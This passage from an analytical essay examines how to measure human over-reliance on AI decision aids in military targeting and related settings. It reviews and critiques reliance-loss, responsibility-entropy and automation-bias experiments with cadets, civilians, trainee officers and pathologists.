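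His d′ within each label is even more relevant to independent judgement. It is still about 2, compared with zero for an officer who tossed a coin, so his answers track the truth beyond what the label reveals.

This calculation requires known answers and many cases of each kind, including lorries that the system labelled as launchers. If an officer confirms every image labelled "launcher", both rates are 100 percent, z is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. This happens whether the officer never looks at the images or looks carefully at a batch without any labelling errors. The method also assumes that the bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true for real images.

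### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

An officer can lose accuracy by following the system too often, or by following it the right number of times in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to separate these losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. When a person with AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who examine the errors in such studies often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much.

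Their *reliance level* is the probability that someone chooses the system's answer, given that it differs from their own. This is the switch fraction again, but they compare it with what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information. That requires four quantities:

- the baseline R₀, the payoff from always following the system or always following oneself, whichever is better
- the benchmark R, the payoff from choosing the better bet in each case
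- Rᵐ, the best payoff for a rational decision-maker who has to follow the system exactly as often as the person did
- B, the payoff the person actually achieved

The losses are then fractions of R − R₀, the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Suppose that, in the example with officers A and B, half of the 40 disagreements concern blurred images and half clear ones. The system is right in 19 of the 20 blurred cases but only 6 of the 20 clear ones. Each correct answer is worth one point. Always following the system earns R₀ = 25 points. A rational officer would follow it on the blurred images and trust herself on the clear ones, which earns 19 + 14 = 33 points with 20 switches.

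Officers A and B both switched 26 times, so they over-relied. A rational officer forced to switch 26 times would switch on all the blurred images and on six clear ones, and could expect 19 + 6 × 0.3 + 14 × 0.7 = 30.6 points. The reliance loss is therefore (33 − 30.6) ÷ 8 = 0.30 for both. Officer A's discrimination loss is (30.6 − 29) ÷ 8 = 0.20. Officer B's is (30.6 − 17) ÷ 8 = 1.70, which exceeds 1 because he scored below the baseline. Telling officer B to trust the system less would address only a small part of his problem, so he needs to learn which images it gets wrong.

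The result depends on what the examiner thinks an officer could have known. If the examiner treats every image as unique and assumes that a rational officer would know the right answer each time, the benchmark rises to 40 points. Officer A's reliance loss then falls to 0.07 and her discrimination loss rises to 0.67, although her decisions are the same. Guo and colleagues identify this as overfitting. They treat the higher benchmark as an upper bound and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases.

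The method also needs a lot of data. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with 200 people making 20 decisions each. The examiner needs each image, both recommendations, the final answer and the correct answer. She also has to put a value on each outcome, which in a military test would mean stating how much worse it is to bomb a bus than to let a launcher escape. The rational decision-maker can only pick between the person's first answer and the system's, so the benchmark leaves out the value of waiting or asking for another image.

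Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants relied on it too much, as Bansal's team had suspected, but this hurt their performance far less than accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. A military test could fail in the same way if the system far outperforms officers on the chosen images, because there would be little useful human judgement to measure.

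The third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, concerns the judge-advisor design. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. Fogliato's team found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo and colleagues found that the two groups had different baselines and benchmarks, so similar accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that they used the advice equally well. Officers who normally see the video and the yellow box together may also behave differently when an examiner makes them answer before they see the box.

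### The share of a decision that the machine does not explain

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure how much of an outcome the person determined. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all possible values of X. A yes-or-no answer that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. The model defines a person's responsibility for an action Z as

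Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

The vertical bar means "given". Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements the system took, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. The ratio is therefore the share of uncertainty about the action that remains once we know everything the system did. If the system only supplies a label Y, and the person's choice X settles what happens, the formula becomes

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

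The score is 0 if the label completely determines the choice, and 1 if the choice is independent of the label.

Take an alarm that sounds in exactly half of all cases, and a person who follows it equally often whether it sounds or stays silent. Her own choices are then evenly split too, so H(X) = 1. If she follows the alarm 95 percent of the time, the score is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

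If she follows it 80 percent of the time, the score is about 0.72. If she ignores it and tosses a coin, the score is 1.0.

Noise raises the score. The coin-tosser gets the maximum score, while an officer who checks 40 correct recommendations and agrees with all of them gets zero. Officers A and B both agreed with the system in 86 percent of their final decisions. If the system's labels were evenly split, and each officer's departures were evenly split between those labels, both officers would score 0.58, even though officer A's departures helped and officer B's did harm. The contrarian correctly scores 0, because the label determines his choice. For an officer who refuses everything, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, so the score is undefined.

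Douer and Meyer partly answer this objection. Their theoretical model assumes a rational person with no internal noise, so anything in the person's behaviour that the label doesn't explain must come from their own evidence. But real people get tired and guess, and an examiner who calculates the score from their behaviour can't separate guesses from evidence.

Douer and Meyer applied the theoretical version to a weapon system that classifies objects and requires a person to authorise or stop each attack. They assumed that the person and the system observe different, uncorrelated properties, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. When the system's d′ was more than double the person's, the person's share fell below 20 percent, and when it was three times the person's, the share was close to zero. When time was ignored, the share was the same whether the person had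 to approve each attack or could only veto it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

But the person in this calculation behaves perfectly. She defers because the system is better than she is, and would do worse if she deferred less. A low score may therefore mean that an officer has little to add, so it doesn't show that she judged badly.

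The score also requires many decisions made under stable conditions. Learning, fatigue or a software update changes the probabilities, so the examiner has to treat the periods before and after separately.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and how responsible they felt. Sixty students acted as factory quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it came from a group of mostly short, intact items or a group of mostly long, defective ones. A red or green square showed the system's classification. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

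Douer and Meyer made the task hard for half the students (d′ = 1) and easier for the others (d′ = 2.3). Every student worked with a weak system (sensitivity d′ = 1) and a strong one (d′ = 2.3). Each gave 100 answers with each system, and the first 50 served as practice. They then answered questions about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

A further experiment gave 30 students the hard task and two strong systems. One was the same as before, and the other caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65 percent of the intact ones.

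| Student and system | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier task, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier task, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, strong system (repeated) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, over-alert system | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The six predictions and the six measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, but two sets of numbers can rise and fall together even when one is far too low. When students with the hard task used the strong system, the model predicted a share of 12 percent and they took 46 percent.

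The extra share did not help the students. Their sensitivity with the system's help was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. The result is also the clearest evidence that a higher responsibility score can come with worse judgement.

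The over-alert system exposed a weakness in the threshold measure. When its square was green, the item was intact 99 percent of the time, but students gave this far too little weight, shifting their thresholds by 0.7 when the best shift was 5.0. However, the square was green in only 20 percent of trials. In the other 80 percent it was red, and the students' threshold was within 0.3 of the best value. An examiner therefore has to consider how often each label appears before interpreting the size of a shift.

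Felt responsibility followed measured responsibility closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between the six averages. This suggests that asking people about their contribution works reasonably well. However, a statistical analysis found that the students' opinion of the system influenced their feelings of responsibility more than their actual contribution did. An officer who has heard that a system is excellent might therefore feel that she added little, even when she caught its mistakes. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who lacked a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

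The students judged rectangles for small rewards, with feedback after every answer. Analysts rarely get such feedback, and without it the students might have misjudged their own contribution. Outside the laboratory, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), by Douer, Meirav Redlich and Meyer, applied the model to a common fault in a dairy's control room. The automation was so much better than the operator that an ideal operator would always comply, which made the operator's calculated responsibility zero. The study covered one type of failure in a simple system, and Douer, Redlich and Meyer present it as a proof of concept.

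### A single past decision

An entropy score describes a pattern across many decisions, so investigators can't calculate it for a single strike that went wrong. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two substitutes, one measuring the person's share of the information and the other measuring how reasonable the action was.

For the share of information, an investigator works out three sets of probabilities: what a rational person would believe from her own evidence alone (h), from the system's output alone (s), and from both together (b). The measure is

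D(b, s) ÷ [D(b, s) + D(b, h)]

where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Take the earlier example of a system that is right 95 percent of the time and labels the truck a launcher. An analyst who sees only a blur should become 95 percent sure, which is exactly where the system's output alone would put her, so her share is 0. If she sees what look like irrigation pipes, the label should raise her estimate from 1 percent to about 16 percent, and her share is about 0.75.

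But these are the beliefs she ought to have had. If the pipes were visible but she barely glanced at them, an investigator who assumes she saw them would still credit her with 0.75.

The measure of reasonableness looks at what she did. It compares the expected value U of her action with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) ÷ e^U(best action)

Suppose striking a launcher is worth 1, striking a civilian truck is worth −2, and refusing is worth 0. At a 16 percent chance of a launcher, approving has an expected value of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 2 = −1.52. Refusing scores 1, and approving scores e^−1.52, or about 0.22. The analyst who saw only a blur and approved contributed no information of her own, but she acted reasonably and would score 1, because approving was the better choice at a 95 percent chance of a launcher.

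The exact number means little, though, and it would be unwise to treat 0.22 as a degree of blame. If the investigator doubled both values, refusal would still be the better choice by the same reasoning, but the score for approving would fall from 0.22 to about 0.05. An inquiry could use the formula to rank an officer's options, provided it fixed the values before it knew the outcome.

### When the advice is a conversation

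All of these formulas assume that the system gives one identifiable piece of advice. A large language model like the one in Maven may give arguments for two options and recommend neither. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone relies on a model if she accepts its argument but rejects its recommendation. If a planner asks the model for a way to cut a supply route, rejects the air strike it proposes and orders an ambush instead, her switch fraction is zero. It would be zero even if the idea of cutting that route had come from the model three questions earlier.

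Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing a person's draft with the final text, by sentence and by paragraph, and tracking what she adopts throughout the exchange. The comparison requires a draft written before the conversation, just as the switch fraction requires a first answer. Similar wording may also be a poor measure of reliance in military planning, since a planner could rewrite every sentence and still keep an assumption she never checked.

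They also propose recording whether people open sources and ask follow-up questions, and planting errors in controlled studies to compare how much people rely on the system when it is right and when it is wrong. In the earlier test of the broken bridge, the examiner could plant an error in the model's output, stating that the bridge is intact, and watch whether the planner opens a recent photograph that shows it is broken.

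## Target-identification experiments with cadets and civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft before and after receiving advice. Three years later, they and a colleague compared some of these civilians with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The experiment didn't train anyone, although Defense One (2026) reported the result as a sign that cadets can be trained to be more appropriately sceptical of AI.

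### The aircraft task

Participants decide whether an aeroplane belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide explains how to tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In five practice rounds, participants see clear images with no time limit and learn after each answer whether they were right.

Ten scored rounds follow, with 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. In the first five, parts of the aircraft are obscured but participants can still work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features is completely hidden. A scored round has three steps:

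1. The participant answers "friendly" or "enemy".
2. A team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gives an identification. The message describes this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still being tested and trained.
3. The screen reminds the participant of the first answer, and the participant confirms or changes it.

In some rounds, the message instead explains that the team could not reach the participant, and the first answer stands.

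The survey software randomly chooses the adviser, the description and whether the advice is correct. The "extensively tested" adviser is therefore wrong as often as the other one, and if right and wrong advice are equally likely, neither is more accurate than a coin toss. Participants don't know this, and the scored rounds give them no feedback that would reveal it. Random advice also contradicts a participant's first answer about half the time, regardless of skill.

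### What the civilians did

The civilians changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This is lower than their switch fraction because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If the adviser disagreed with half of their first answers, and nobody changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people's knowledge of AI to affect how often they switched to its answer. Based on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it, they predicted that people with no background in AI would distrust it, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it appropriately. To test this, they built an index from 0 to 1 that combined a two-question quiz with questions about people's exposure to AI and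 their use of it. The predicted chance of switching to the AI's answer was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top.

The fall is less certain than the rise. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and nobody scored above about 0.9 on the whole index. The 16 percent figure appears to be the fitted curve's value at an index of 1. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary table, the published coefficients give about 19 percent, nearly the same as at the bottom of the index.

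The switching rate also can't show who relied on AI appropriately. Horowitz and Kahn interpret a rate of 20 percent among the least knowledgeable participants as a sign of aversion to AI, but a lower rate of 16 percent among the most knowledgeable as a sign of balance.

Horowitz and Kahn also have some evidence on whether people switched to the AI's answer in the right cases. For people who had done badly in practice, they measured how often a switch corrected a mistake rather than creating one. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches were corrections, as one would expect from guessing. The share rose to nearly 70 percent among those with the most background. This supports their theory better than the curve does, because it takes into account which answers were correct.

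People who got every practice round right later switched to the AI's answer 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. This is sensible, because a person who can't identify the aircraft has more to gain from advice. People also switched more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still being tested.

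Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians could stand in for soldiers because fairly junior personnel would do this job and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians. The comparison with West Point cadets tested this assumption.

### The cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that 236 cadets completed the task in May 2025. The director of a compulsory course on international relations had emailed 529 cadets, offering bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets who took part with the 702 people in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

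A trial counted as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. The analysis used only the five easier rounds, to make sure participants could have checked the advice. Cadets made this error in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent.

A further analysis covered only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. The estimated chance of following the wrong advice was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3), and the intervals don't overlap. The analysis also accounted for each person contributing several trials, so a few civilians who followed wrong advice unusually often are unlikely to explain the gap.

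The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the message described extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The young civilians switched about equally often, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The cadets switched almost as often with a human adviser (6.1 percent of rounds) as with an AI (6.5 percent), so they seem to have been cautious about advice in general rather than about machines.

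Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response to testing as a sign of calibration. The response was reasonable given the message they received, but the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. The experiment shows that cadets take a system's reputation into account, but it can't show whether they would notice a reputable system performing badly.

### Which trials were counted

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice from the AI, in 44.4 percent of cadet trials and 45.1 percent of civilian trials. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice. This conclusion may result from a problem with the denominators of those percentages.

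According to the paper, the analysis kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier trials. If 44 percent of these had an AI adviser, as in the cadet trials overall, that makes about 519. Random advice should contradict the first answer in half of them, or about 260, but the paper reports 516 trials. For the civilians, the same calculation gives about 1,580 easier trials with an AI adviser and 790 contradictions, but the paper reports 1,592 trials. Both reported totals seem to include all the easier trials with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant.

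The adjusted figures support the same conclusion. They are about double 3.9 and 9.0 percent, as expected if the advice was correct in half of the trials behind those lower figures, since following correct advice could not cause an error.

If so, some of the "aversion" comes from people who already agreed with the AI. A cadet who correctly answers "enemy", gets the same answer from the AI and keeps hers would count as having rejected correct advice because she did not switch. The table shows an estimate of how much this matters, assuming that half the advice was correct and that first answers in the easier rounds were right as often as in practice (77 percent of the time for cadets and 52 percent for civilians).

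| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the analysis (reported) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice (reported) | 229 | 718 |
| Trials with correct advice (estimated) | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already right (estimated) | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong (estimated) | 59 | 382 |
| Wrong first answer kept (estimated) | 30 | 304 |
| Share of wrong first answers kept | 51% | 80% |

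On these estimates, most of the cadets' 229 "rejections" were agreements. When they were wrong and the AI was right, cadets kept their mistake about half the time and civilians about four times in five. The cadets would then have been much better than the civilians at accepting good advice, and the paper's finding that the two groups were equally averse would no longer hold. Its finding that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice would also no longer hold, at least for the cadets, who would have made 20 errors of one kind and about 30 of the other.

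The same adjustment widens the gap in automation bias between cadets and civilians. A participant can be misled only if their first answer was right, but the number of trials suggests that the adjusted percentages also include people whose first answer was wrong. If so, cadets who started with a right answer switched to a wrong one about 11 percent of the time (8.3 ÷ 0.77), and civilians did so about 35 percent of the time (18.2 ÷ 0.52).

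These rough numbers imply that civilians abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. That is odd, and it suggests that their first answers had improved since practice. The direction of both results holds as long as cadets' first answers were right more often than civilians' and half the advice was correct. The paper reports overall switching rates of 14 and 23 percent in its summary tables but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text, and doesn't explain the difference. The reconstruction needs checking against the paper's table of the four outcomes and its trial-level data, which would show how many first answers the AI contradicted.

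### Whether training explains the difference

The cadets clearly did better than these civilians, whichever denominators are right. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it.

A simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The young civilians got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got them 50 percent. Many of them had apparently not learned to tell the aircraft apart, even with clear images and unlimited time. It is reasonable for such a person to switch answers when an extensively tested system disagrees, and the switch is weak evidence of how they would treat advice on a task they understood. The cadets got 77 percent right, so they usually had good reason to keep their own answers.

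Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. The practice score had no significant effect. But five rounds with two possible answers measure skill poorly, since someone who guesses every time has a 19 percent chance of getting at least four right. An effect of skill would also be hard to see if the analysis counts every trial with wrong advice. Skilled participants are less likely to give up a right answer, but they have more right answers to give up, so the two effects partly cancel out.

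A difference in attention could produce the same pattern. The cadets took part at the request of their course director, while polling companies recruited the civilians. Someone who clicks through a survey without studying the images will do no better than chance in practice and will have no reason to resist the advice. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful than the civilians before they arrived.

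The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point holds for identifying the aircraft but less well for judging the advice, because the words "AI algorithm" may have meant something different to a student in 2025 than to one in 2022.

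The cadets scored much higher than the civilians on the index of AI background, averaging 0.41 against 0.25, but the index did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in the adjusted analysis. One would expect it to if education about AI explained the difference between cadets and civilians, which remained after accounting for the index. Kahn and colleagues also say that the cadets' background puts them further along the earlier study's curve towards good calibration. In the fitted version of that curve, however, switching peaks at an index of about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. This comparison is loose, since the two studies weighted the index differently and the raw averages peak lower, but it doesn't support the education explanation.

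None of this rules out an effect of training. To test for one, West Point could give a randomly chosen half of a class a course on AI advice, then test everyone before the other half takes it. In a separate experiment, researchers could coach civilians until they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, then measure how much of the gap remained. If the gap closed, armies would do better to teach analysts to recognise vehicles than to teach them about automation bias.

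Even a successful course might not help with every kind of mistake. The experiment measured errors of commission but not omission, because participants in the rounds without advice had no chance to revise their answers. It therefore doesn't show whether cadets would notice a second truck that the software had failed to mark.

Participants also had no time to get used to a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. So a cadet who resists bad advice a few times in a 12-minute survey might still miss one bad label after 500 good ones.

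### Experiments in Israel and Australia

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Psychologists had already studied military decision aids more broadly. For example, a 2023 article in *Military Psychology* by Mary Frame and colleagues examined how such aids affect thinking and performance when people plan routes for gathering intelligence. Kahn and colleagues take their definition of decision-support systems from that article. They want their own experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces and officers in the middle or late stages of their careers, any of whom may react differently from students.

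*Black Box Warfare*, the Israeli study that found algorithm aversion among 2,015 military personnel, tested people closer to those who would use these systems. Shereshevsky (2026), one of its three investigators, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they compared recommendations from a decision-support system with recommendations from human intelligence officers. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from the officers, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Danger to civilians alone can't explain this difference, so the comparison partly answers the earlier objection that refusing a strike may be good judgement when civilians are nearby.

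This difference may not deserve to be called aversion. If participants had good reason to think that intelligence officers were more reliable than the software, they were right to prefer the officers. The investigators found no evidence of automation bias, but the approval gap can't rule it out, because a participant who approved every strike from either source would show no gap.

The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. They may have examined the software's recommendations more carefully, as the abstract reproduced by Schneier suggests, or the details may only have made the recommendations more persuasive. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

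An Australian experiment tested how people respond to wrong labels. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol with a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past a member of the patrol. In some clips the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and in others either a gun or a phone. The trainees shot by moving a crosshair and clicking, and were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

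Dobos and colleagues filmed the scenes with volunteers and then added labels like those of Athena AI, a system that draws boxes around objects and names them. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. This design is close to the counterfactual test of independence, but trainees don't have to give an answer before seeing the label, because the experimenters can compare how often they shoot in each condition.

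The labels had no detectable effect on the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they could see. A trainee is right to ignore a label that identifies a clearly visible camera as a rifle, but one who ignores all labels would also miss a correct warning about a rifle that is hard to make out.

With 81 trainees making about 970 decisions, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. If a third of the clips had correct labels and a third had incorrect ones, and trainees shot in about half of each, a difference of 7 percentage points between the two sets of clips could still be due to chance. An effect of that size would mean that a wrong label changed the outcome for seven of every 100 people approaching the patrol.

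## Experiments on stress, time pressure and interface design

Everyone in the West Point aircraft task worked under time pressure, so the results don't show how cadets would have treated the advice if they'd had more time. An experimenter has to vary the time limit and keep everything else the same to measure the effect of time pressure. Several teams have done this with civilians, including one that tested professionals on a task from their own job.

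### Cognitive surrender

The Wharton experiments, in which people followed an AI's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, included a test of this kind. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and distinguishes it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep reasoning about the result.

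Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give a short rationale for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random.

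In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Another 238 people could consult the chatbot. They got 71 percent right when it gave correct answers and 31.5 percent when it gave wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

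The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Shaw and Nave didn't record a first answer, but a rough correction is possible if we assume that people who ignored the chatbot did as well as people who never had it, and that those who consulted it would have done equally well alone. The overall result of 31.5 percent then implies that people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong got about 19 percent right instead of 46. On these assumptions, wrong advice eliminated nearly six in ten of the right answers they would otherwise have given.

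The second experiment gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 people as long as they liked.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right advice followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

By this count, the time limit didn't make people follow wrong advice more often. They followed right advice less often, but the difference between these two changes could be due to chance.

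A pooled analysis of all three experiments, limited to cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, gives a different impression. Overall, people adopted the wrong answer ("surrender") 73 percent of the time, rejected it and found the right one 20 percent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7 percent of the time. With the 30-second limit, the last two figures were 6 and 14 percent, which leaves 80 percent for surrender. Shaw and Nave estimate that the limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering rather than finding the right answer, but their confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88. It is unclear why surrender is 80 percent here and 72 percent in the table, though the two analyses may treat unanswered puzzles differently.

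In the pooled figures, nearly three-quarters of people's rejections of wrong advice led to the right answer overall, but fewer than a third did with the time limit. An override rate would count all of these rejections as signs of independence. It would also count a hurried officer's decision to replace the system's wrong coordinates for a launcher with other wrong coordinates.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, but still followed most of the wrong advice.

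Because the payment and the feedback came together, it is unclear which of them helped. Soldiers have stronger reasons to be careful than a 20-cent payment, but they rarely learn within seconds whether a target was real. If the feedback helped most, by revealing how often the chatbot was wrong, little of the improvement would carry over to a command post. The experiments most closely resemble the situation of a staff officer who asks a language model a question she could work out herself. They apply less well to an analyst whose screen already shows a yellow box, because the analyst can't choose whether to see the advice.

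### Right judgements overturned by wrong advice

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are reliable only when that share is high enough. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate this share in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate beside each one. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real detection model that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

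Rosbach and colleagues counted a correct judgement as overturned when the expert first put the sample on the correct side of the 25 percent threshold for one DNA test, the AI put it on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 second estimates (7 percent), while the AI's advice corrected a mistake in another 29. The advice therefore overturned slightly more correct threshold judgements than it corrected wrong ones. It still reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, so an evaluator who reported only the average error would have missed the overturned judgements.

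Right judgements were lost 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. The spoiled estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance.

The 7 percent is also hard to interpret. The 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so 7 percent isn't the probability that an expert gives in to wrong AI advice. No one repeated the task without the AI, either. A pathologist who estimates 27 percent one day may estimate 22 percent two weeks later without any advice, and if the AI was wrong about that image, the change would count as automation bias.

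The researchers' measure of reliance has a similar weakness:

reliance = |second − first| ÷ (|second − AI| + |second − first|)

If an expert first estimates 30 percent, the AI estimates 50 and the expert then says 20, the score is 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25, although the expert moved away from the advice. The average score rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown. Hurried experts may have relied on the AI more, or their estimates may have become more erratic.

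In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data with a regression that treats the second estimate as a mixture of the first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had almost as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, and more under the countdown than without it. Unlike the reliance score, this method takes into account the direction in which the expert's estimate moved. But an expert who looks at the image again without relying on the AI will also tend to end up near the AI's estimate if it is accurate, and an erratic first estimate will predict the second one poorly. A further round without advice would show how much of the shift the AI caused.

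More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and so did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Time pressure barely changed how confident the experts said they were. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which uses the same data, reports an average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Commanders therefore might not be able to rely on analysts to say when they are too rushed to judge properly.

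This study is probably the most relevant of these to image analysts, because its participants did a familiar task with a model that worked badly on some unfamiliar images. The countdown was less realistic. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pathologists feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, and analysts with a queue of targets are in a similar position. They can spend longer on one case by hurrying the next, which a fixed countdown doesn't allow.

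### Why hurry does not always raise reliance

Other studies of time pressure have produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and others in which people depended more on automation when hurried, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less.

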